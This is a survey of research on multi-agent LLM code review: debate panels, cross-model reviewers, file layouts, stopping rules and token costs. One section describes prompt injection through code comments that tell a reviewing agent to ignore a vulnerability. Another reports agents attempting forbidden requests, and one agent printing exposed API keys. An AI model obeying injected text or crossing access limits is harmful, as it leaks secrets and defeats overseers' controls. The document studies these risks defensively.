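In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel of three agents that had to decide whether supplied evidence supported a claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. A skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, much like a prosecutor. An advocate defended the claim, and a domain expert checked whether the evidence covered every part of it.

Each agent gave its own verdict, then read the others' arguments and could revise that verdict. This took two rounds and six model calls. A fixed program then combined the verdicts, so no agent acted as judge. Two matching votes decided the outcome, and the skeptic could reject the claim only if the vote was split.

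Ji compared the panel with a single judge on six sets of claims. Each set had equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

| Dataset | One judge | Panel | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | 4.5 to 12.4 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 |
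| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

The panel did reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one, and on average it scored 1.1 points higher. The discussion may not explain this gain, because the single judge was a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the datasets, the panel scored between 1.3 and 2.3 points lower than that judge on each. The panel's accuracies in that comparison do not match its scores in the table, so the panel must have differed in some way. Measuring what the other five calls add would require an experiment with one GPT-5.5 Chat judge.

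The panel's internal records show that the correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors was between 0.67 and 0.93, depending on the dataset. Since two votes settled the outcome, these two agents could outvote the skeptic even when they were making nearly the same judgment as each other. The skeptic was more independent on some datasets than on others. The correlation between its errors and the advocate's was only 0.29 on WiCE, but 0.98 on Composed.

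The second round also added little. A typical second-round argument scored as very close in meaning to something an agent had already written in the first. Ji concludes that discussion mostly changed how willing the panel was to accept a claim. That shift helps when the panel was too strict or too lenient, but it adds no evidence.

Rewriting the prompts did not solve the problem. Ji tried seven alternative prompts on 120 new claims, and the best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. It corrected seven claims, all ones on which the original panel had abstained. Because this was the best of seven prompts, the improvement could be due to chance, although it was similar on a second set of 120 claims. The panel got 49 of the first 120 claims wrong under every prompt.

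### Adding a reviewer from another model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewers received only the finished piece in a fresh context.

Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85, or 56.7%. But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

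The two models still missed many of the same planted errors. Claude found 56 errors in its single review. The mixed pair found 85 and missed 65, but it should have found about 96 if the two models had missed errors independently. Song also chose one of the better pairings for the main result. Across repeated runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

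A second model can introduce new false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the other models came from gaps in their knowledge. Most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A defender could refute them by checking current documentation, but a judge running on the same model as the reviewer might accept them.

It also matters which model writes and which reviews. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 116 programming tasks. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

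| Author of the code | Without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5's review fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Claude's review added 18.1 points to GPT-5.5's score, but GPT-5.5 could gain 12.9 of those by revising its own work. The best mixed arrangement did no better than Claude working alone. Adding a judge might reduce the number of broken programs, because the reviewer would have to state a flaw and defend it before anyone changed the code.

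*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a small pilot closer to everyday use. An agent answered a question about a real codebase, and an agent from another provider reviewed the finished answer. In 8 of 20 pairs (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%), the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer.

Codex made a useful point in six of its ten reviews of Claude's answers, while Claude did so in two of its ten reviews of Codex's. The two models reviewed answers to different tasks, so these numbers do not show which model reviews better. A Claude model decided which points were useful, and no person checked its decisions. The pilot had no reviewer from the same provider as the model being reviewed, so it cannot show that changing provider made any difference.

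Xu and Chen found a more practical problem in their own software, which had counted some failed reviews as complete, including some where the reviewer received only part of the answer. If a reviewer sees 1% of an answer and reports no problems, its report looks the same as one that found the whole answer sound. They later found that a reviewer could crash after producing a verdict and still count as successful. Because the software had not recorded which reviewers crashed, they excluded the first 25 observations of a follow-up study from the main analysis.

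### Someone has to have the right answer

A discussion can only choose a correct answer if an agent proposes one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate this supply of correct candidates from the system's ability to recognise them. They call the cases in which at least one agent is right but the majority is wrong "recoverable headroom". The gain from discussion over a simple vote is:

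Gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of cases with recoverable headroom, where the first vote was wrong but at least one agent was right, and R is the share of those that discussion corrects. N is the share of cases in which no agent was right at first, and I is the share of those in which discussion produces the right answer. V is the share of cases that the first vote got right, and L is the share of those in which discussion changes the right answer to a wrong one.

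For example, suppose agents vote on 100 findings. The majority is right on 70, only a minority is right on 12, and no agent is right on 18. If discussion then corrects the group on 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but makes it wrong on 3 of the 70, the group is right on 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 more findings.

Zhao and colleagues tested groups of four agents, made by slightly altering the weights of a small model and chosen because they tended to get different questions right. In one group based on Qwen3-4B, at least one agent had the right answer to 84.0% of 300 questions before any discussion, while the majority was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. Discussion raised the majority's accuracy by four points, but agents also abandoned correct answers, and the number of questions that at least one agent got right fell by 23.

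The orchestrator should save the prosecutor's and defender's first opinions before they exchange arguments, so that the judge can still consider a finding the prosecutor later withdraws. If neither side has noticed the real problem, the judge needs another source of information.

### What executed checks can settle

Running the code can provide that information. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A coding agent had to make a function reject any value other than true or false. It made the function check whether the value was in `(True, False)` and added a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the function still accepted 1. Several reviewers could easily overlook this error, but a test with the input 1 exposes it.

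Guo and colleagues asked six older or smaller models to review patches written by GPT-5.4. Organising the information about a patch without checking it led them to reject more faulty patches but also more acceptable ones. With the information organised this way, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the faulty patches and 86% of the acceptable ones on a small development set.

When reviewers also saw the results of the official tests, on 122 other patches, five of the six caught more faults and rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two classified every patch correctly. The same tests defined the right answers, so a reviewer could do well just by believing the results, but four of the six still made mistakes.

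Development teams usually lack a complete set of official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the code before the patch, which ensures that each test checks something missing from that code. The system also looked for errors the patch introduced, and sent any undecided case to a reviewer.

| Author of the patches | Patches | Faulty patches rejected | Acceptable patches rejected |
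|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 121 | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 80% | 67% |

A rejection by this system was very weak evidence that a patch was faulty. About 74% of all the GPT-5.4 patches were faulty, and the rates in the table imply that about 76% of the rejected ones were. Most of the wrong rejections happened after the automatic checks were inconclusive.

A test can appear to confirm a flaw that does not exist. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, a test meant to detect a leak in a library instead measured its own calculation, and so appeared to prove the leak. Running the same test on a version without the alleged flaw would guard against this, because a valid test should no longer detect the flaw.

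Some disputes are about a text that cannot be run, such as the C++ language standard. When Agarwal applied the method to that standard, agents wrote 587 small programs and ran them through several compilers. Where the compilers disagreed, the agents compared the results with the standard. The agents could use the disagreements to decide what to check, but not to establish which compiler was right.

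### Matching the remedy to the error

The four remedies address different causes of shared error:

| Cause of the shared error | Remedy | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents all search in the same way | Different instructions | An agent with a new task recovered the lcms2 flaw | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| An earlier text or argument misleads the agents | Different contexts | Khullar and colleagues largely avoided a bias toward the model's own work by moving it to a new context | Errors that the model makes in any context |
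| The agents learned the same mistake in training | Different models | A second model found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that Agarwal's other agents had approved | Errors common to both models |
| The agents misunderstand what the program does | Executed checks | One test run refuted the OpenSSL flaw | Behaviour that the test does not cover |

In another of Agarwal's campaigns, three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order. A reviewer with a fresh context corrected them, but it also used a stronger model, so either difference could have helped.

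If a short test can settle a finding, running it is a better use of the budget than adding another reviewer. A fresh context is also easy to try, since it needs no second model. Where no good test exists, a reviewer from another model family is worth trying, but the team should first measure its accuracy on similar work. New role instructions alone are the weakest remedy for a gap in knowledge, as the 49 persistent errors in Ji suggest.

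All four remedies depend on a correct description of what the work should do. If the orchestrator says the pagination function should count pages from 1 when it should count from 0, every agent will judge the code against the wrong requirement.

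## Why do the agents communicate through files?

Files let the orchestrator decide what enters each agent's context. If the prosecutor, defender and judge shared one conversation, each would read everything that came before, including abandoned searches, test output and the other agents' reasoning. This material can distract an agent or bias its judgment, a problem called context pollution.

### Distraction and anchoring

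Irrelevant text draws a model's attention away from the text it needs. *CodeDelegator* (2026) describes this problem in coding agents, where debugging output from one subtask stays in the context during the next. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed 150 chatbot conversations and classified about 14% of turns as polluted by earlier text. In one of those turns, the user added a new location to a story and the model confused it with an earlier one.

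Reading another agent's opinion can also anchor an agent's judgment, pulling it toward that opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave it a low earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random. With these prompts, seven of the models gave lower scores on average, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The effect was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points, and may be zero there.

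A second test was closer to a judge's task. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that another model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. Telling the model to disregard earlier ratings helped in one experiment and failed in another. Leaving the rating out of the judge's input is more dependable, because the rating then cannot anchor the judge's decision.

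### A layout for the files

In a file-based review, each role starts in a fresh context, reads only the files the orchestrator names, writes one structured file and ends. It keeps no memory for the next review, much like the stateless roles in Wahi's PROCTOR. The orchestrator passes each role the paths of its files and does not copy their contents through its own context.

One possible layout is:

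```
review-014/
  work/            frozen copy of the code
  spec.md          what the code should do
  findings.json    written by the prosecutor
  rebuttals.json   written by the defender
  checks/          results of tests
  verdicts.json    written by the judge
  log.jsonl        record of every step
```

| File | Prosecutor | Defender | Judge | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `work/` and `spec.md` | Read | Read | Read | Writes once, before the review |
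| `findings.json` | Write | Read | Read | Read |
| `rebuttals.json` | No access | Write | Read | Read |
| `checks/` | No access | Read | Read | Runs the tests and writes the results |
| `verdicts.json` | No access | No access | Write | Read |
| `log.jsonl` | No access | No access | No access | Adds entries only |

The orchestrator runs the tests that the agents request, so no agent can alter a result. For the pagination function, the first entry in `findings.json` could be:

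```json
{
  "id": "F1",
  "version": "9c41e7",
  "location": "pages.py:2",
  "claim": "get_page returns one item too many",
  "test": "ten items, n=0, size=3",
  "argument": "The slice includes position 3."
}
```

The `version` field holds a fingerprint of the frozen work, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the work changes. Because the claim and the argument are in separate fields, the orchestrator can list the claims alone without asking a model to rewrite anything.

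The orchestrator can also reject an incomplete file before starting the next agent. The example handoff in UT Austin's lecture slides, *Sequential subagents*, lists the status, evidence, commands the agent ran and any open questions. But a well-formed file does not prove that the agent that wrote it received all of its input, as Xu and Chen found with their review software. The log should therefore record the fingerprint and size of every file that each agent received.

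Files alone don't remove pollution. If `findings.json` contained the prosecutor's whole transcript, the defender and the judge would still read all of it.

### Song's tests of a fresh context

Agarwal's paper on Refute-or-Promote supports fresh contexts by citing a study by Song, in which fresh-context review beat same-session review (p = 0.008). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 0.8% of the time. The current version of Song's study gives much weaker support.

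*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces with five planted errors each. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. Song later used the same pieces to compare models.

| Review | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 0.372 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.286 |
| Fresh session, piece and original request | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.238 |
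| Same session, one review | 0.257 | 0.286 | Excluded | 0.271 |
| Same session, second review | 0.187 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.217 |

The figure of 0.008 comes from the first run alone, the only one in which the fresh session came first. Song later audited the records and excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. Across the remaining runs, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

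The fresh session still beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Even that comparison is flawed because the fresh sessions produced reviews in English and the same-session ones in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the English findings. Khullar and colleagues' experiment on models rating their own patches is better evidence for using a fresh context.

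A fresh session also uses fewer tokens. Song puts it at about 5,000, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical session that produced the work.

### Further rounds and drifting reviews

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second round of review would help. In two versions, the reviewer wrote questions after the first round, and a new session reviewed the piece with those questions. One of these versions also gave the new session an author's answers. In a third version, a new session reviewed the piece with no information from the first round. Song pooled the findings from both rounds.

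| Procedure | Real errors found, of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second review with neither | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

F1 is higher here than in the first study because Song improved the matching program. In every case, the second round found a few more real errors but raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, false alarms rose by 62%.

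The scoring exaggerates the loss because it also penalised a reviewer for reporting the same real error twice, and an orchestrator can merge duplicates. A rough calculation from the averages, leaving duplicates out, still puts one review ahead, but by less, with an F1 of about 0.41, compared with 0.37 for a second review with questions and answers and 0.35 for a second with neither. These reviews also had no defender or judge to remove false alarms, so the extra real errors might be worth more in a full review.

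Some second-round reviewers criticised the conversation about the work instead of the work itself, which Song calls "Review Target Drift". In one pilot case, three of four new findings were complaints about the author's answers. Song then told reviewers to look only for errors in the work, but the average number of false alarms fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5. This drift is a reason to keep the rebuttals away from the prosecutor.

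### The orchestrator's own context

If the orchestrator is itself an agent, its context can become polluted too. In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026), an orchestrator that kept every agent's material in one context had a steering accuracy of 60% with three agents and 21% with ten.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from ordinary work. Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, had four subagents changing a codebase when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. Each of two status checks copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context, where it stayed for every later turn. The orchestrator estimated that the checks had used more tokens than the subagents' duplicated work, but Garg had no token counts to confirm this.

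Garg now tells the orchestrator not to fetch a transcript just to answer a simple question. In a file-based review, the orchestrator can instead check whether `findings.json` exists and is complete. An ordinary program can do this check without a language model, which avoids polluting the orchestrator's context.

In Garg's sessions, one subagent temporarily set aside uncommitted changes across the whole repository while others were writing to it. Nothing broke, but the same command during a review could change the code while an agent was reading it, so each agent needs its own copy. Garg also found that subagents did not inherit instruction files that were active in the main session, so the orchestrator has to include each role's instructions in the list of files that role should read.

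### What should the judge read first?

The layout gives the judge the work, the findings and the rebuttals, but leaves open the order in which it reads them.

| What the judge reads | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The work and both sides' arguments together | It can compare all the evidence | A persuasive argument may anchor it |
| The work and the bare claims | It has to examine the code itself | It may miss a rebuttal that the defender found |
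| The work first, then the arguments | It forms a view before anyone argues | It may become committed to that view, and the extra step costs more |

A judge that reads only the arguments would use even fewer tokens, but it could not correct their omissions. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) measured a similar loss by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare pairs of answers to 1,500 prompts. In one condition, the model listed evidence from both answers and chose between them in the same call. In another, it saved the evidence and chose in a second call, using only that record.

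Removing the original answers lowered agreement with human preferences from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5. It also made the verdict change more often when the order of the answers was reversed. Singh's comparison also added a second call, so it does not fully isolate the effect of removing the answers. But listing evidence while keeping the answers worked about as well as ordinary judging, so asking for evidence probably did not cause the drop.

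Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that access to source material can matter more than the choice of judge. They had models look for errors in answers based on retrieved documents. The most capable judge scored an F1 of 0.217 without the documents, while a mid-tier judge with them scored 0.336.

However, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with all of it, and adding ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a code review, the orchestrator could first give the judge the lines each side cites, then let it open other files. Limiting the judge to a fixed 11% would be risky because the decisive check may be far from the alleged flaw.

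The judge's files should continue to include a description of the intended behaviour. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than any other input they varied. Song found that two weaker reviewers had slightly higher F1 scores without the requirements, but did not test whether those differences were due to chance.

Telling a judge to form its own view first does not ensure that it does. When Qiu and Gill ran the MARS procedure, they instructed each reviewer in the prompt to work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed one. That prompt already contained both the request and the solution, so nothing enforced the order.

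The orchestrator can make the judge assess the work before reading the arguments by splitting the review into steps. The judge first receives the work, the intended behaviour and the claims without their supporting arguments, much as some of Agarwal's reviewers do, and saves a provisional verdict on each claim. The orchestrator then releases the arguments, and the judge must cite a line of code or a test result to change a verdict. This is a reasonable compromise, but neither Singh nor Kumar and colleagues tested it, and the judge could still keep its first verdict when it should change it.

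### Enforced turns and an append-only log

zolcal's *debate*, a different program from latere-ai's of the same name, lets two agents from different companies review each other's work through two files. `CHANNEL.md` holds the messages and `signal.json` records whose turn it is. A small program checks the second file every few minutes and wakes the agent whose turn has come. No model runs when nothing has changed.

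Agents post through a command that refuses messages out of turn, allows only one open discussion at a time and limits its length. The command writes each message to the log before it updates the turn, so the other agent never starts its turn before the entry is complete. The log is append-only, so agents correct an entry by adding a new one. This preserves the order of events, including any finding that the prosecutor later withdraws. The log can also supply statistics on accuracy.

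The append-only rule holds only if agents use the command. An agent with write access to the folder could presumably edit the log directly, although a version history would show the change. In a three-role review, it is safer to let only the orchestrator write to the log.

According to zolcal, a typical review between Claude Code and a GPT-5.5 agent took about five minutes, most of it spent rerunning tests. The program has no judge, and a human decides whether to accept the work. The program also cannot ensure that messages are accurate. In one incident, an unattended agent made an outdated claim about the code because it relied on the message history without checking the repository. zolcal now recommends that every verdict cite the exact version of the code and the number of tests run.

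The same precaution would help with any stale file. Before starting the defender or the judge, the orchestrator should compare the fingerprint in each file with that of the frozen work. If they differ, it should reject the file and repeat the step that produced it.

### What summaries leave out

A short file can omit the fact that decides a finding. According to UT Austin's slides, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first when one agent summarises another's summary. In the pagination example, the defender reports that one caller rejects negative page numbers but that it cannot see the other callers. If a summary kept only "the caller rejects negative numbers", the finding would be dismissed when it should stay unresolved.

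*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes similar changes to restrictions that one agent passes to another. Shortening a message can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, and repeated agreement can make an objection look like part of a consensus.

Agents seem to lose information mostly through repeated summarising. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out the rules of simulated worlds and passed them on in notes. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. A review can go further by giving the judge the original findings and rebuttals, with separate fields for conditions and open questions.

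### Instructions hidden in the work

The files under review can contain instructions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that an attacker could write a comment or variable name telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text as a command when it should treat it as data.

A fresh context does not protect an agent from a malicious instruction hidden in a comment, because the agent has to read the work. Files may even spread the attack, since the defender and the judge will also read the comment if the prosecutor quotes it in `findings.json`. The orchestrator can limit the damage by giving the roles no network access and no way to change the work, but a hidden instruction could still influence a verdict.

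### A rules file and a gate

The access table has no effect if it exists only in the agents' instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) responded to a 278-word rules file. The agents worked on small software projects with the rules file, with a neutral file of about the same length, or with neither. Dhuri switched off their permission prompts and scored their code with tests they could not see.

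Three of the agents also faced temptations to cross a boundary, such as a forbidden route to a service, a destructive shortcut, or text in the project telling them to send an access token elsewhere. In some runs, an ordinary program called a gate sat between the agent and a mock service, where it blocked and recorded any request on a list.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs covered by the gate records, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every one. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file, although the service rejected three of them.

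Dhuri cannot say whether the rules file prevented crossings. Because of a script error, runs on the boundaries involving the service always had the gate, with or without the rules file. The five attempts are also too few to compare. The gate had a perfect record partly because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and could list them.

The clearest result is that the agents interpreted the same file differently. Codex CLI scored 99.0% on the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule in the file required some requests to carry an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another required the agents to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the key where the task had not specified it, while the others followed the task. Codex CLI's interpretation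 was defensible, but a rule that depends on the reader's interpretation cannot serve as an access control.

A review can enforce its access table by running each role in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the files the role may read. The orchestrator makes the work read-only and copies out the role's one output file. The environment still has to be set up carefully. Dhuri's accidentally contained access keys for four AI companies, and one agent printed all of them.

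### Would a shared conversation be simpler?

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among agents. Its first principle is "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". Cognition considers it insufficient to copy the original request to each agent, because earlier messages and tool results may affect what the request means.

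*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives this objection some experimental support. With equal token budgets, a single agent usually did best on questions that required combining several facts. A sequence of agents did better only when the researchers damaged the context heavily in certain ways, such as masking much of the text. The single agent stayed ahead when they added distracting sentences, so irrelevant text alone may not justify separate contexts.

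Review agents have different needs, however, because they are supposed to disagree. Cognition later reported that Devin and its separate review agent worked best when they shared no context beforehand. This is the company's account of its own product, but it limits the earlier principle. Agents building parts that must fit together need to know each other's decisions, while a reviewer can work from the finished product.

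With separate contexts, the prosecutor does not see the author's reasons, so it may report a deliberate choice as a flaw. The author should put any constraint that affects correctness in `spec.md`, where all three roles can read it, but can leave out the reasoning that led to the code. For a small change, one session may still be sensible, since Song's results do not show that a fresh review beats a single self-review.

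## When should a review be stopped?

A review with a single exchange of arguments ends when the judge has ruled on every finding. A review needs a stopping rule if any step can repeat, such as when an author repairs the code and resubmits it, or when an agent has to redo an unreadable file.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. In one, the program added each of the model's answers to the message history and called the model again if the answer had requested a web search. The loop could end only if the model answered without requesting a search, and each repetition made the next call longer.

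Hou and colleagues stress that a limit has to cover the steps that repeat. For instance, a cap of three rounds won't stop a defender that keeps rewriting a malformed file within the first round. Their scan covered only loops visible in the source code, so it would miss two agents that keep rewording the same argument.

### Circuit breakers in ordinary software

Programmers often call a rule that halts a failing process a circuit breaker. According to *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in the book *Release It*. The breaker sits between a program and a service that may fail, and has three states:

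- Closed: Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: Once failures reach a threshold, the breaker returns an error immediately without calling the service.
- Half-open: After a waiting period, the breaker lets one trial call through. Success closes the breaker, and failure restarts the wait.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the wait gives the system time to fix whatever caused the failure.

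Agent tools use the term more loosely, for almost any fixed rule that halts a run. Some keep the waiting period. frankbria's *Ralph for Claude Code*, which runs a coding agent repeatedly until a project is finished, waits 30 minutes after a halt and then tries again. Waiting makes sense for an overloaded server, but it won't settle a dispute between a prosecutor and a defender. A review halted by a dispute should stay halted until something changes, such as a new test result or a person's decision.

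### Six triggers

In the table, a round is one pass through the prosecutor, defender and judge. An ordinary program can apply all six tests if the agents write structured files.

| Trigger | Test |
|---|---|
| Cap on rounds | The review has completed its maximum number of rounds |
| No change | The findings and verdicts are the same as after the previous round |
| Repeated finding | A finding has the same code version, location and failing input as a dismissed one, and no new evidence |
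| Persistent disagreement | A finding has stayed unresolved for a set number of rounds without a new test result or cited line |
| Malformed output | One role has returned an unusable file a set number of times in a row |
| Spending limit | The tokens used so far plus the estimated cost of the next step exceed the budget |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests detecting a lack of progress by checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical. Models rarely repeat themselves word for word, so in a review it is safer to compare the location, test and verdict of each finding. When nothing has changed, the review is finished if every finding has been upheld or dismissed, and stalled if any are still unresolved.

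A similar comparison can catch repeated findings. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose program computes a fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and inputs, then looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. The program warns first, then asks the user whether to continue if the call recurs. In the pagination example, "the page has four items" and "the last item appears again on page 1" describe the same flaw in different words. They would match if the fingerprint were computed from the location and failing input instead of the wording.

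The first time the prosecutor repeats a dismissed finding, the orchestrator can answer with the earlier verdict. If the prosecutor raises it again, a person should look at it, because the dismissal may have been wrong. latere-ai's program similarly ranks unresolved findings higher the more rounds they have survived, adding one to the count if the prosecutor has attacked the same point again.

Disagreement can also persist while both sides keep changing positions. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a two-agent debate that ends early if the agents keep swapping answers, from A and B to B and A and back again. A test that checks only for unchanged positions would miss this. In a review, the same swap would occur if the prosecutor withdrew a finding just as the defender conceded it, and both then reversed.

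The orchestrator needs to count malformed output separately, because such output is a technical failure and not evidence about the work under review. It must also never fill in a missing verdict. In Wahi's placeholder incident, the judge stopped returning ratings, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The measured error fell only because the human ratings happened to be closer on average to 3 than to the judge's real scores. Similarly, a review program that recorded every missing verdict as "dismissed" would report no problems if the judge crashed.

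### What each round costs

Suppose the work is 20,000 tokens long and all three roles read it in every round. Just reading the work uses 3 × 20,000 × r = 60,000r tokens over r rounds.

The arguments add to this. In VulTrial, for example, Widyasari and colleagues give the prosecutor the other agents' earlier output from the second round on. Suppose each role writes 1,000 tokens per round and every role rereads all the arguments from previous rounds. The defender also reads the current findings, and the judge reads the current findings and replies. The total is then:

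Tokens read = 60,000r + 3,000r + 4,500r(r − 1)

The second term covers the current round's arguments, and the third covers rereading the earlier ones.

| Rounds | Reading the work | Reading the arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 180,000 | 36,000 | 216,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 105,000 | 405,000 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 435,000 | 1,035,000 |

Ten rounds therefore use more than 16 times as many tokens as one. A budget of 500,000 tokens, the example in the documentation for ugiordan's *adversarial-reviewing*, would cover five of these rounds but not six. The orchestrator should check the budget before a round starts, because a review that runs out of tokens halfway will have produced arguments that no judge will read.

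These figures assume that each role reads its material once per round. An agent that runs commands usually sends its context to the model again at every step, so actual use could be much higher. For the same reason, a limit on calls is a poor substitute for a limit on tokens. frankbria allows 100 calls an hour by default but notes that one call can use more than 100,000 tokens. It also offers a token limit, which is off by default.

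### Limits in published tools

Limits of three and five recur in these tools. *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* (2026), a blog post, describes a review program by alecnielsen that halts after three iterations without progress or five iterations of continued disagreement. The post estimates a worst case of about 21 calls for three iterations, consistent with the seven calls per iteration it outlines. At that rate, a dispute lasting five iterations would take 35 calls.

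frankbria documents the same pair of numbers for a different purpose. That program halts after three loops without a file change or five with the same error. skills.sh's *circuit breaker* has nearly identical rules, while ralph-starter's *circuit breaker* halts after three consecutive failures or five repeats of one error. All three tools supervise agents that write code or work through tasks, so their tests do not transfer directly to a review. A prosecutor and a defender are supposed to leave the code unchanged, and a rule that required file changes would halt every review that reached a fourth round.

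Even a coding loop can stop too early if it defines progress too narrowly. An earlier version of frankbria's program did not count changes the agent had already committed to version history, so it could have halted a productive run.

Tools built for review mostly cap the number of iterations. skills.sh lists a file by wiseiodev in which two reviewers check each other's findings until only trivial ones remain, for up to three iterations by default. Forward Future's *The Clodex adversarial-review loop* alternates between review and repair for up to five iterations.

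| Tool | Purpose | Stops after |
|---|---|---|
| frankbria | Writing code | 3 loops without file changes, or 5 with the same error |
| ralph-starter | Writing code | 3 consecutive failures, or 5 repeats of one error |
| wiseiodev's file on skills.sh | Review | Only trivial findings remain, or 3 iterations |
| Forward Future | Review and repair | Approval, only acceptable findings remain, or 5 iterations |
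| latere-ai | Review and repair | A steady state, or a turn limit (6 in the example) |
| ugiordan | Review | Each reviewer's findings stabilise, usually after 2 or 3 passes, followed by one round of challenges |

The repeated use of three and five looks like convention, because the tools apply these numbers to different events and frankbria presents them as defaults that users can change.

### Evidence for a particular limit

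The most direct test of a cap on rounds comes from question answering. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions separately, then each revised its answers after reading those of two others. Debates that stopped at round 3 averaged 77.3% accuracy over five sets of questions, compared with 76.9% for 14-round debates, and used about a fifth of the tokens. Accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that three is the best number.

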